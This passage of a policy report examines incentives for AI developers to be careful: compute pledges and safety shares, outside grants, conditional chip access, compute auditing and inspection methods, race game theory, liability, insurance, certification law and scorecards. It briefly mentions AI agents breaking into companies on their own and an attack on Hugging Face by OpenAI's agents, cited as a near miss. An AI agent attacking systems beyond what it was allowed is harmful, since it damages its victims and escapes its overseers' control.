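| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | OpenAI, to its own researchers | None | Nobody outside | Insiders say the team got far less than 20 percent |
| Anthropic's 2026 disclosure | Anthropic, to its own researchers | None | Embedded evaluators, under current plans | About 6 percent of research compute in one week |
| Grants to outside researchers | Charities, governments, chip and cloud companies | A suitable research project | The funder | Running, but small |
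| Early or cheaper chips | Chip makers or cloud companies | The developer passes an audit | An outside auditor | No known offer |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies | The receiving country regulates frontier AI | Undecided | A proposal |
| US export licences | American chip makers | Mostly security | The Commerce Department | Running, without a safety standard for AI models |

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

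In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to spend four years devoting "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem. Ten months later, both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing about six people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to the promised 20 percent. It relied on OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reset every quarter, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more chips between budgets. The team still published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous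 and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had already said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

One source said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

Five US senators later asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that it would, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. But he also wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment. It expected many teams to contribute, but described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. Under Kwon's reading, those existing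 efforts could count towards the 20 percent.

The words "secured to date" matter even more. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the researcher Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled every year. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and that amount grew at the same rate, it would have 2,700 units in the fourth year. Reserving 20 units every year, the most generous of the readings above, would then take up only 0.7 percent of its compute.

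The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded. But rivals deciding whether to trust OpenAI had no official figures and learned about the shortage from resignations and leaks.

### The safety shares of 2026

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI used about 12 percent. Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and capping the share that AI research agents can use, but did not commit to either.

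The 6 percent can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 percent, because it leaves out the compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers. It also covers a single week, so it doesn't show whether safety's share is rising or falling. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. Repeated measurements by outsiders would be much better evidence than the company's estimate for one week.

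In August 2026, OpenAI, which had paused some frontier training, said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figure matches the one in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, and monitoring does use compute for safety, but its purpose is to catch misbehaviour in current systems, whereas the pledge was for research on controlling future ones.

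A safety share also doesn't determine which other uses of compute the company cuts. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take extra safety compute from serving customers or from research into more capable models. If the compute comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers get more time, but customers wait longer for better services.

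In Gan's main example, moving compute from customers to safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. Committing a fixed share of compute to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work worsens outcomes only slightly in the model, unless the safety work also advances capability. This gives some support to pledges like OpenAI's. But in Gan's model a regulator sets the lab's limits, and a company that took chips away from its customers on its own could lose those customers to a rival.

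### Compute for outside researchers

Academics who study AI safety often can't afford to run large models. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives them free time on 80 Nvidia A100 chips, which came out in 2020. Researchers apply with a project, and the centre decides which projects qualify.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is larger. The British government launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million, as well as up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached about £27 million. Most of this is money rather than compute, though researchers can spend grants on chips or people.

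In October 2026, Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, supplied through British cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. That averages $50 million a year. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, or about $50 million every eleven hours.

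Safety researchers can also get computing time on public research clouds. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since January 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Both serve many fields, so safety researchers compete for time with people working on medicine or climate.

These grants make more safety research possible, and outsiders can publish results that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. But the grants do little to change a developer's own incentives, because a company that neglects safety loses nothing when a university receives free computing time. Outsiders also can't use donated chips to study a frontier model unless its developer lets them.

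### Early or cheaper chips for careful developers

Askell and colleagues suggested early access to new compute as a reward for safe conduct. A chip maker could ship its newest chips first to developers that had passed an audit, and to the rest six months later.

The value of such a head start depends on how fast chips improve. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, the rate given earlier, a chip six months newer delivers about 19 percent more computation for the same money. That is equivalent to a 16 percent discount, and it lasts only until the other developers get the same chip. Chips improve in jumps from one generation to the next, so the advantage could be larger around a major launch. When chips are scarce, being near the front of the queue may be worth more than any discount.

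This reward would cost taxpayers nothing, but a chip maker has little reason to offer it. If it delayed a large customer that failed an audit, it could lose the order to a competitor. Suppliers also have conflicts of interest. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, a developer it would then have to treat impartially. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and also competes with it. If Google moved Anthropic to the back of the queue, citing safety, outsiders would reasonably wonder whether that was the real motive.

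A common rule for all suppliers would remove the fear of losing orders. But an agreement between chip makers to refuse or delay a customer could break competition law, so the rule would probably have to come from a government.

### Chips for Peace and US export policy

Governments can offer chips to other countries too. In his 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply chain to build a club of countries with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting the first two. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear assistance.

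A country without its own chip industry would gain access to hardware or AI services by joining, and could lose that access by staying out. This combination of reward and penalty could work even on a government that doesn't expect other countries to be careful. But the members would have to agree on what counts as adequate regulation, and the countries that make the chips would have the most influence over that decision.

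In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to share chips, within political limits. The hard part is that the sender has to tolerate the risk that the receiving country will misuse the chips. Renting out computing time would reduce this risk, because the owner can cut off a country that breaks the rules, whereas a country that has bought the chips can keep using them.

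The published conditions on US chip exports mostly concern who gets the chips and how well they guard them. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have let approved companies build large data centres abroad if they met security standards. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May and has made separate deals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

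In January 2026 the department also began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Exporters had to show that American buyers would not face a shortage, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The test covers what the hardware can do but not the AI models that the buyer will train on it. The government therefore already has a process for granting access to chips on conditions, but to reward safety it would have to add a safety standard and find someone to check compliance.

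### When does compute count as safety compute?

The same chips can train a more capable model and test it for deception, so counting a company's chips doesn't show how much computing power it uses for safety. Many projects also serve both safety and capabilities. Training models on human judgements, for instance, began as safety research and later made ChatGPT possible.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, deal with this by counting any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define. Their example of a disclosure divides a company's compute as follows:

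| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Suppose all the "other" research is safety work. The company could truthfully report a safety share of 4 percent of its compute, or 6 percent of its research compute (4 out of 68). If it added the misuse classifiers, it could report 8 percent of all compute. If it reclassified 10 of the 64 points of capability research as safety work, safety research would rise to 21 percent of research compute (14 out of 68), even though the company would be using its chips exactly as before.

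The strict definition prevents the last of these moves. But a developer judged on its safety share would get no credit for safety research that also made its models more useful, so it might do less of that research.

### What records could show

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen's plan describes how an auditor might verify it. A company would log every job its chips run, along with the person responsible, the chip-hours used, and the code and data. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

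Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If only a hundredth were mislabelled, the chance would be 26 percent. Somebody would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

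Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would have too much to gain by cheating. A developer could run capability research on chips outside the log, or describe it as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to get around it.

If the error is 6 percent of all compute, the measurement is accurate enough to check some promises but not others. Dean and Larsen illustrate pacing with a company that cuts its capability work from 66 to 20 percent of compute, a change an auditor could easily detect. But a 6-point error is larger than the 4 percent the company uses for other research. Auditors could therefore enforce a cap on the research share more reliably than a minimum for safety.

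### What inspections and hardware could show

Between rival states, an inspector may not be able to trust the log or read the company's code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey methods for this harder case:

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips have not left the building | Undeclared chips; what any chip is doing |
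| A verifier re-runs some logged jobs in a data centre both sides trust | The company ran the code it declared | Jobs outside the log; why the company ran them |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Smaller runs; research that needs little communication |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip's memory matches the declared job | Successful tampering; the purpose of the job |
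| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Intentions and mislabelled projects | Anything staff don't know or won't report |

Slow connections can limit training while allowing ordinary use because training moves much more data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the updates that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. But limiting training does not separate safety work from capability work. Safety researchers also need to train models, and companies use finished models to generate data and run experiments for the next ones.

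Inspectors can also limit how much computing a company could be hiding by accounting for the rest. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify how 90 percent of those hours were used, the company has at most 720,000 left for a secret project. That is reassuring only if the forbidden project needs more, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed.

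When Scher and Thiergart wrote, inspectors could have started counting chips at once, but most of the other methods still needed years of development. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the secure processor could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify that data centres follow rules about what they compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides had checked.

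Both reports assume that the cheater is a government with ample resources. An auditor with legal backing who works inside a company and can read its code has an easier task. But even a complete and accurate log can't show whether the research it lists makes models safer. METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence on how fast the company's research was accelerating and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

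### Who gains from compute rewards?

Like the safety-only subsidy, a gift of compute restricted to safety work can still speed up the race. If a company was already going to use 6 units of compute for safety and receives 6 free units, it can move its own 6 to capability research. It would still have used every donated chip for safety, so a funder couldn't detect the shift from the log alone. The funder would need to know how much total compute the company used for safety before and after the gift. Grants to universities are less risky in this way, since most universities aren't trying to build frontier models.

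Discounts also favour large companies. The earlier example of a certified subsidy took a quarter off the price of compute. That would save Anthropic almost $10 billion a year at its current spending of close to $40 billion. A small developer with a compute bill of $4 million would save $1 million, about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. Charging small developers less for audits, or capping the discount, would narrow the gap. Governments also seem unlikely to pay for such a large discount, given that Nvidia's entire British pledge is $250 million.

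Whoever controls the reward also gains power over the developers and countries that come to depend on it. A government could threaten to withhold chips during a trade dispute, or from a company whose politics it disliked. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an auditor chosen by someone other than the supplier would make such threats harder. These safeguards would be less useful to a foreign country, which can't easily appeal against an American export decision and may prefer to build its own chips, even if they are worse.

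## Payments, liability and insurance

Besides compute, companies can gain or lose money, legal protection or customers depending on how careful they are. Some of these incentives already affect AI companies, but others exist only in theoretical models or in bills that failed.

| Incentive | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Rivals punish or reward one another | Modelled |
| Lawsuits | In use, but no court has dealt with an AI catastrophe |
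| Required insurance | In use for nuclear and environmental damage; only proposed for frontier AI |
| Extra damages for near misses | Proposed |
| Government backstop for huge losses | In use for nuclear power; only proposed for AI |
| Voluntary AI insurance | On sale, with limited cover |
| Immunity for certified AI | Proposed in California; removed before the bill passed |
| Purchasing conditions | Proposed in California; vetoed |
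| Windfall clause | Modelled; no frontier developer is known to have signed one |

### When firms copy the winner

Most of the models described so far assume that companies calculate their best move. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that companies copy whichever strategy is doing well. It uses evolutionary game theory, which treats strategies like traits that spread through a population.

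In the model, pairs of firms race for a large prize. A safe firm pays for precautions and moves one step per round. An unsafe firm pays nothing and moves s steps per round, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability h. The payoffs below are averages per round for s = 1.5, ignoring the small sums firms earn along the way. A payoff of 100 equals the whole prize divided by the number of rounds a safe firm needs to finish.

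| Chance of disaster, h | Each of two safe firms | Unsafe firm against a safe one | Each of two unsafe firms | Better for the firms | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Speed | Unsafe conduct |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | Safety | Unsafe conduct |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Safety | Safe conduct |

A safe firm that races an unsafe one gets nothing. An unsafe firm can earn more than 100 because it finishes in fewer rounds.

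Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones when h is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent here. But safe conduct spreads only if it does better than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires ½ + 0 > (1 − h)(s + s/2), so h must be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, firms end up in a race that leaves them all worse off. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes this range as the only one that needs regulation.

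The middle zone contains both games from the worked example at the start, a Prisoner's Dilemma below about 67 percent and a Stag Hunt above that. Carelessness still spreads in the Stag Hunt because a firm loses so much by being the only careful one.

How fast a practice spreads depends on how closely firms watch one another's results, which is measured by β. A firm earning f₁ copies one earning f₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))). If an unsafe firm earns 60 and a safe one earns nothing, the safe firm copies it with a probability of 65 percent at β = 0.01 and 99.8 percent at β = 0.1.

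Retaliation doesn't help in this model. A firm can start out safe and then copy its rival's last move, but an unsafe rival keeps the lead it gained in the first round and wins the prize. This suggests that it is risky to rely on repeated play to keep developers careful when the prize is large and the race is short.

### Punishment, reward and over-regulation

Han and colleagues then let safe firms change a rival's speed by giving up some of their own. A safe firm could punish a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or reward a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff.

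In the middle zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe conduct at least as much as reward did. It could work even if the punisher lost as much speed as its target, which is rarely true in simpler models of cooperation. A reward works only if it gives the rival more speed, g, than it costs the giver, k. Givers then have the advantage over unsafe firms when

h > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

With s = 1.5, a reward that costs the giver 1.5 and gives the recipient 3 lowers the threshold from 78 to 44 percent. But firms that accept rewards without giving any do better than firms that give them, so givers stay rare. The givers still help by drawing firms away from unsafe conduct.

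Punishment can hold firms back too much when the danger is low. In the 20 percent row, both firms gain by going fast, but cheap, effective punishment still slowed them down. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and found that rewards did not cause it. They therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

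The warning about over-regulation is less persuasive for catastrophic risks, because in the model a disaster hurts only the careless winner. In the 20 percent row, two unsafe firms together earn 120 and two safe firms earn 100. If the unsafe firms' speed also caused more than 20 in expected harm to outsiders, society would be better off with the safe firms.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) examines a narrower rule, under which firms can promise each other to be safe and are punished only if they break the promise. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduced unsafe conduct in the middle zone without suppressing useful speed elsewhere. In practice, a careless company could decline to make a promise, so it would need some other reason to make one.

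Small fines do little to deter unsafe development when the prize is large. In the original version of the model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe firm may be caught in any round, and if so it earns nothing for that round. Han and colleagues found that adding this penalty did not change their results. A developer racing for a trillion-dollar market might likewise treat a fine of a few weeks' revenue as a cost of doing business.

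In the model, raising the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 percent moves firms from the middle zone into the safe one, but a similar change made no significant difference to human players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. The two set-ups differ, so this does not refute the model, but it is a reason not to trust the model's exact thresholds.

### What a company can lose in court

Courts can impose much larger penalties than a rival can. Under California law, for example, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

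Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what the company owns. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion. A safety measure that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would save society $5 billion in expectation but save the company only $0.25 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

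Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The leading developers are less judgment-proof than this example suggests. A company worth $1 trillion could in principle lose that entire amount, and the $2 billion measure would then be well worth paying for. But much of the company's value consists of expected future profits, which could vanish in the same disaster, leaving victims with far less. A catastrophe could also cost more than $1 trillion.

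Victims also have to show that someone is legally responsible. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, notes that computer misuse laws are written on the assumption that the intruder is human, and that it is unclear how far product liability applies when an AI agent breaks into a company on its own. A developer that expects to avoid liability has less to fear from a lawsuit, even if it could afford to pay damages.

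### Required insurance, near misses and backstops

A government could require developers to insure themselves against harm to others. Insurers would charge for expected losses before any disaster, so a safer developer would pay less every year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that this insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy cover for losses it would never have to pay. Studies of environmental damage support this theory and suggest that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

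In the example above, halving the risk reduces a fair premium by $0.5 billion for every $100 billion of cover. The $50 billion company would need about $350 billion of cover before the $2 billion safety measure paid for itself. Insurers must also be able to tell safe developers from dangerous ones. If they charge both the same, insurance weakens the incentive to be safe, because developers no longer bear even the losses they could have paid.

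Where insurers can't offer that much, courts could make companies pay for near misses. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. Suppose a certain kind of failure causes 100 small accidents for every catastrophe, and that a catastrophe costs $1,000 billion. A court could add $10 billion to the damages for each small accident. A company with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe should expect one small accident, so its expected extra damages would be $10 billion, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

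This works only if small accidents come before the catastrophe, share a cause with it and are common enough. With only ten small accidents per catastrophe, the company would owe $100 billion for each one, more than it could pay. Courts would also have to estimate how many small accidents occur per catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a possible test case, but experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred about how close it came to something worse. In the United States, a 2003 Supreme Court decision also makes punitive damages hard to defend if they are more than nine times the actual harm. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, contrary to the aim of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

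With a government backstop, the state pays losses above a set amount, so insurers can cover the rest without risking ruin. American nuclear power offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, operators buy private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators must contribute. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any further loss. The shared pool gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants, which would be useful among AI developers.

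A backstop needs a fee that depends on how safe each developer is. If the government paid everything above $10 billion in the example and charged nothing, taxpayers would take on $9.9 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. The developer would have even less reason to buy the safety measure.

### The insurance market in 2026

Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses because they did not exclude them. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, has since issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI. The broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

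*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state filings of such AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 already in force. The count comes from a company that sells insurance. A filing shows that an insurer may use the clause, not how many customers have it in their policies. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a lawyer who handles insurance disputes says insurers will probably start using the clauses soon.

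These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later accident on that project. But the exclusions could also put pressure on AI developers, since a customer without insurance may demand proof that a product is safe. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* predicts that this will produce clearer safety standards, as happened after insurers became nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s.

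Insurers have little history to help them estimate AI losses. They also rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a factory's faulty vision system that approves an entire run of defective products before anyone notices.

In September 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, following a similar move by Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements for AI agents, and outside testers attack the product every quarter. Customers of a certified agent get cover through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is supposed to prevent. The coding company Lovable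 received certification in August 2026.

This is the closest the market has come to making insurance depend on an audit. A certifier that also bears the losses has a reason to be strict, although it earns nothing from applicants it rejects. But the scheme covers products such as coding agents, not a developer's decision to train a more dangerous model. There is no public evidence that any insurer charges a frontier developer less for passing a safety audit.

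The developers themselves can't buy enough cover. In 2025 Semafor reported that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. The $350 billion in the earlier example is more than a thousand times as much. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, and *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that its insurance did not cover all of it. In the IPO filing, from October 2026, Anthropic warns investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay, and discloses that it has promised to cover certain losses of others without any upper limit.

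EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. This would help victims if other creditors couldn't claim the money, but a company still couldn't pay victims more than it has.

Researchers disagree about whether a bigger insurance market would make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cited by LawAI, doubt that insurers will set prices in a way that encourages safety. LawAI argues that insurers could do so with the right intervention. Experience with cyber insurance partly supports the doubts. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI premiums will eventually depend on safety practices, but acknowledges that cyber insurers have struggled to work out which security controls reduce losses, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires. This is even harder for frontier AI, because insurers can't learn from a series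 of catastrophes.

### Legal protection for certified AI

Instead of making careless companies pay more, a government could let careful ones pay less. California considered this in Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models and applications, and certification would protect companies in court. The protection shrank as the bill advanced:

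| Version | What certification or an audit does in a lawsuit | Who approves the private bodies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Attorney General |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome | Attorney General |
| Law signed on 9 September 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case | Government Operations Agency |

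Supporters argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. The offer of immunity would also have given developers a reason to volunteer. The sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

Consumer groups objected that certification would shield companies from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the original bill, *SB 813* (2025), describes a taxi company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the taxi company nor the developer. The committee also feared that companies would do the minimum needed for a certificate and then stop looking for dangers. Certifiers competing for business might lower their standards, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their approval.

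The shield would also have removed liability where it works best. The $50 billion company in the earlier example can pay for an accident that costs $100 million, so liability gives it a full incentive to prevent one, and immunity would remove that incentive entirely. For the $1,000 billion catastrophe, immunity would remove only the weak incentive worth $0.5 billion. A narrower bargain could protect certified companies from punitive damages, for example, while leaving them liable for the harm itself.

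Business groups opposed the early bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms such as "heightened care", and the trade group TechNet preferred existing standards bodies. Lawyers for consumers pointed out that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards to show that it had been careful.

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), comes close to that last position. It lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but nobody has to hire one. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. A designated organisation may take payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company can still choose its assessor, so the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's audits unreliable remains. According to CIO Dive, on the same day Governor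 Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

The law therefore does more to identify competent auditors than to reward companies for hiring them. A good audit may help a developer defend itself in court, but nobody will know how much until judges have decided some cases.

### Government purchasing

Certification could also help a developer win customers if a government bought only audited AI, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This would matter only if the contracts are worth more to a developer than the advantage it gains by cutting corners, and if the government is willing to turn down the most capable product when it hasn't been audited.

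In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 892, which would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had adopted a purchasing standard for them. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying it would delay important projects and make them more expensive.

Buyers can also punish a company for its restraint. The US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude. By June 2026, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Whatever the merits of that dispute, other developers could see that they might lose a large customer if they refused certain uses. Government purchasing would depend less on which officials are in charge if written conditions applied to every supplier.

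### The windfall clause

Companies could also make winning the AI race less important. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits to benefit humanity broadly. The promise would cover only profits too large to earn without an economically transformative breakthrough. Firms would have to commit before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, while the promise still cost them little.

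*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model by Armstrong and colleagues to include the promise. In that model, enmity measures how much worse it is to lose to a rival's working AI than to win. The promise makes the race safer when the losers also benefit from the donations, because competitors then have less reason to take risks to avoid losing. If nobody valued the donations, they would shrink everyone's payoffs in the same proportion and leave the race unchanged.

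In the earlier example, the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, and both know these numbers. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win with safety just below s − 0.2, or lose and get an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. It tries to win only if s is more than 0.2/e, so the leader can choose safety up to that level and stay ahead. When enmity e is 1, the risk of disaster is 80 percent, as before. If the winner donates half its profits, and both teams value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. If the winner donates 80 percent, the leader can be completely safe.

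Real rivals would probably value the donations less than that, especially if the winner chose where the money went. An independent fund with agreed purposes would help. The clause also covers only profits, so it would do nothing about a company that wants to win for prestige or power, or a government that fears a foreign rival.

A windfall clause is also hard to enforce, because it takes effect only once the winner has become extremely rich and powerful. In the closest real example, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns in 2019 at 100 times their money, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor had reached it.

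## Public praise, criticism and scorecards

Careful companies can also gain customers, staff and goodwill, provided that people know they are careful. Askell and colleagues counted praise among the rewards for safe conduct, and it needs no contract or new law. It can come from four groups:

| Who | What they can give or withhold | What they need to know | What they can see now |
|---|---|---|---|
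| Customers | Sales | Whether one product is safer than another | Public incidents, refusals, published tests |
| Recruits and staff | Their skills | Whether the company gives its safety teams enough time and compute | Recruits see public statements and hear from friends; staff see much more |
| Investors | Money | Whether carelessness will cost the company more than caution | Financial filings, lawsuits, insurance cover |
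| Officials | Contracts, trust, lighter rules | Whether the company keeps its promises | What it publishes, plus anything the law makes it report |

Praise works only if people can tell careful companies from careless ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a company gains 1 by cutting corners. Suppose a good reputation is worth 3, and the public judges companies correctly 80 percent of the time. A careful company can expect 2.4 from its reputation and a careless one 0.6. The difference of 1.8 is more than the 1 gained by cutting corners, so the company does better by being careful. If the public is right only 60 percent of the time, the difference falls to 0.6 and the company does better by cutting corners. If the public is guessing, careful and careless companies can expect the same benefit from praise, however valuable a good reputation is.

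Auditors could make these judgements more accurate, but most scorecards still rely on what companies choose to publish.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

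The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, but that doesn't show that joining makes a company more careful. The commitments may have suited the largest developers best.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, partly because those that made no images or audio passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent.

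The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because they list Palantir's score as zero in the text and 100 percent in a table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but only five had reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attributed the reporting of capabilities to market forces.

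The scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score no better than one with no security. Wang and colleagues also left out leaks and news reports, so companies controlled their own scores. OpenAI got full credit for advancing safety research, even though its Superalignment team was reportedly short of compute. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because the companies might have done the same without them.

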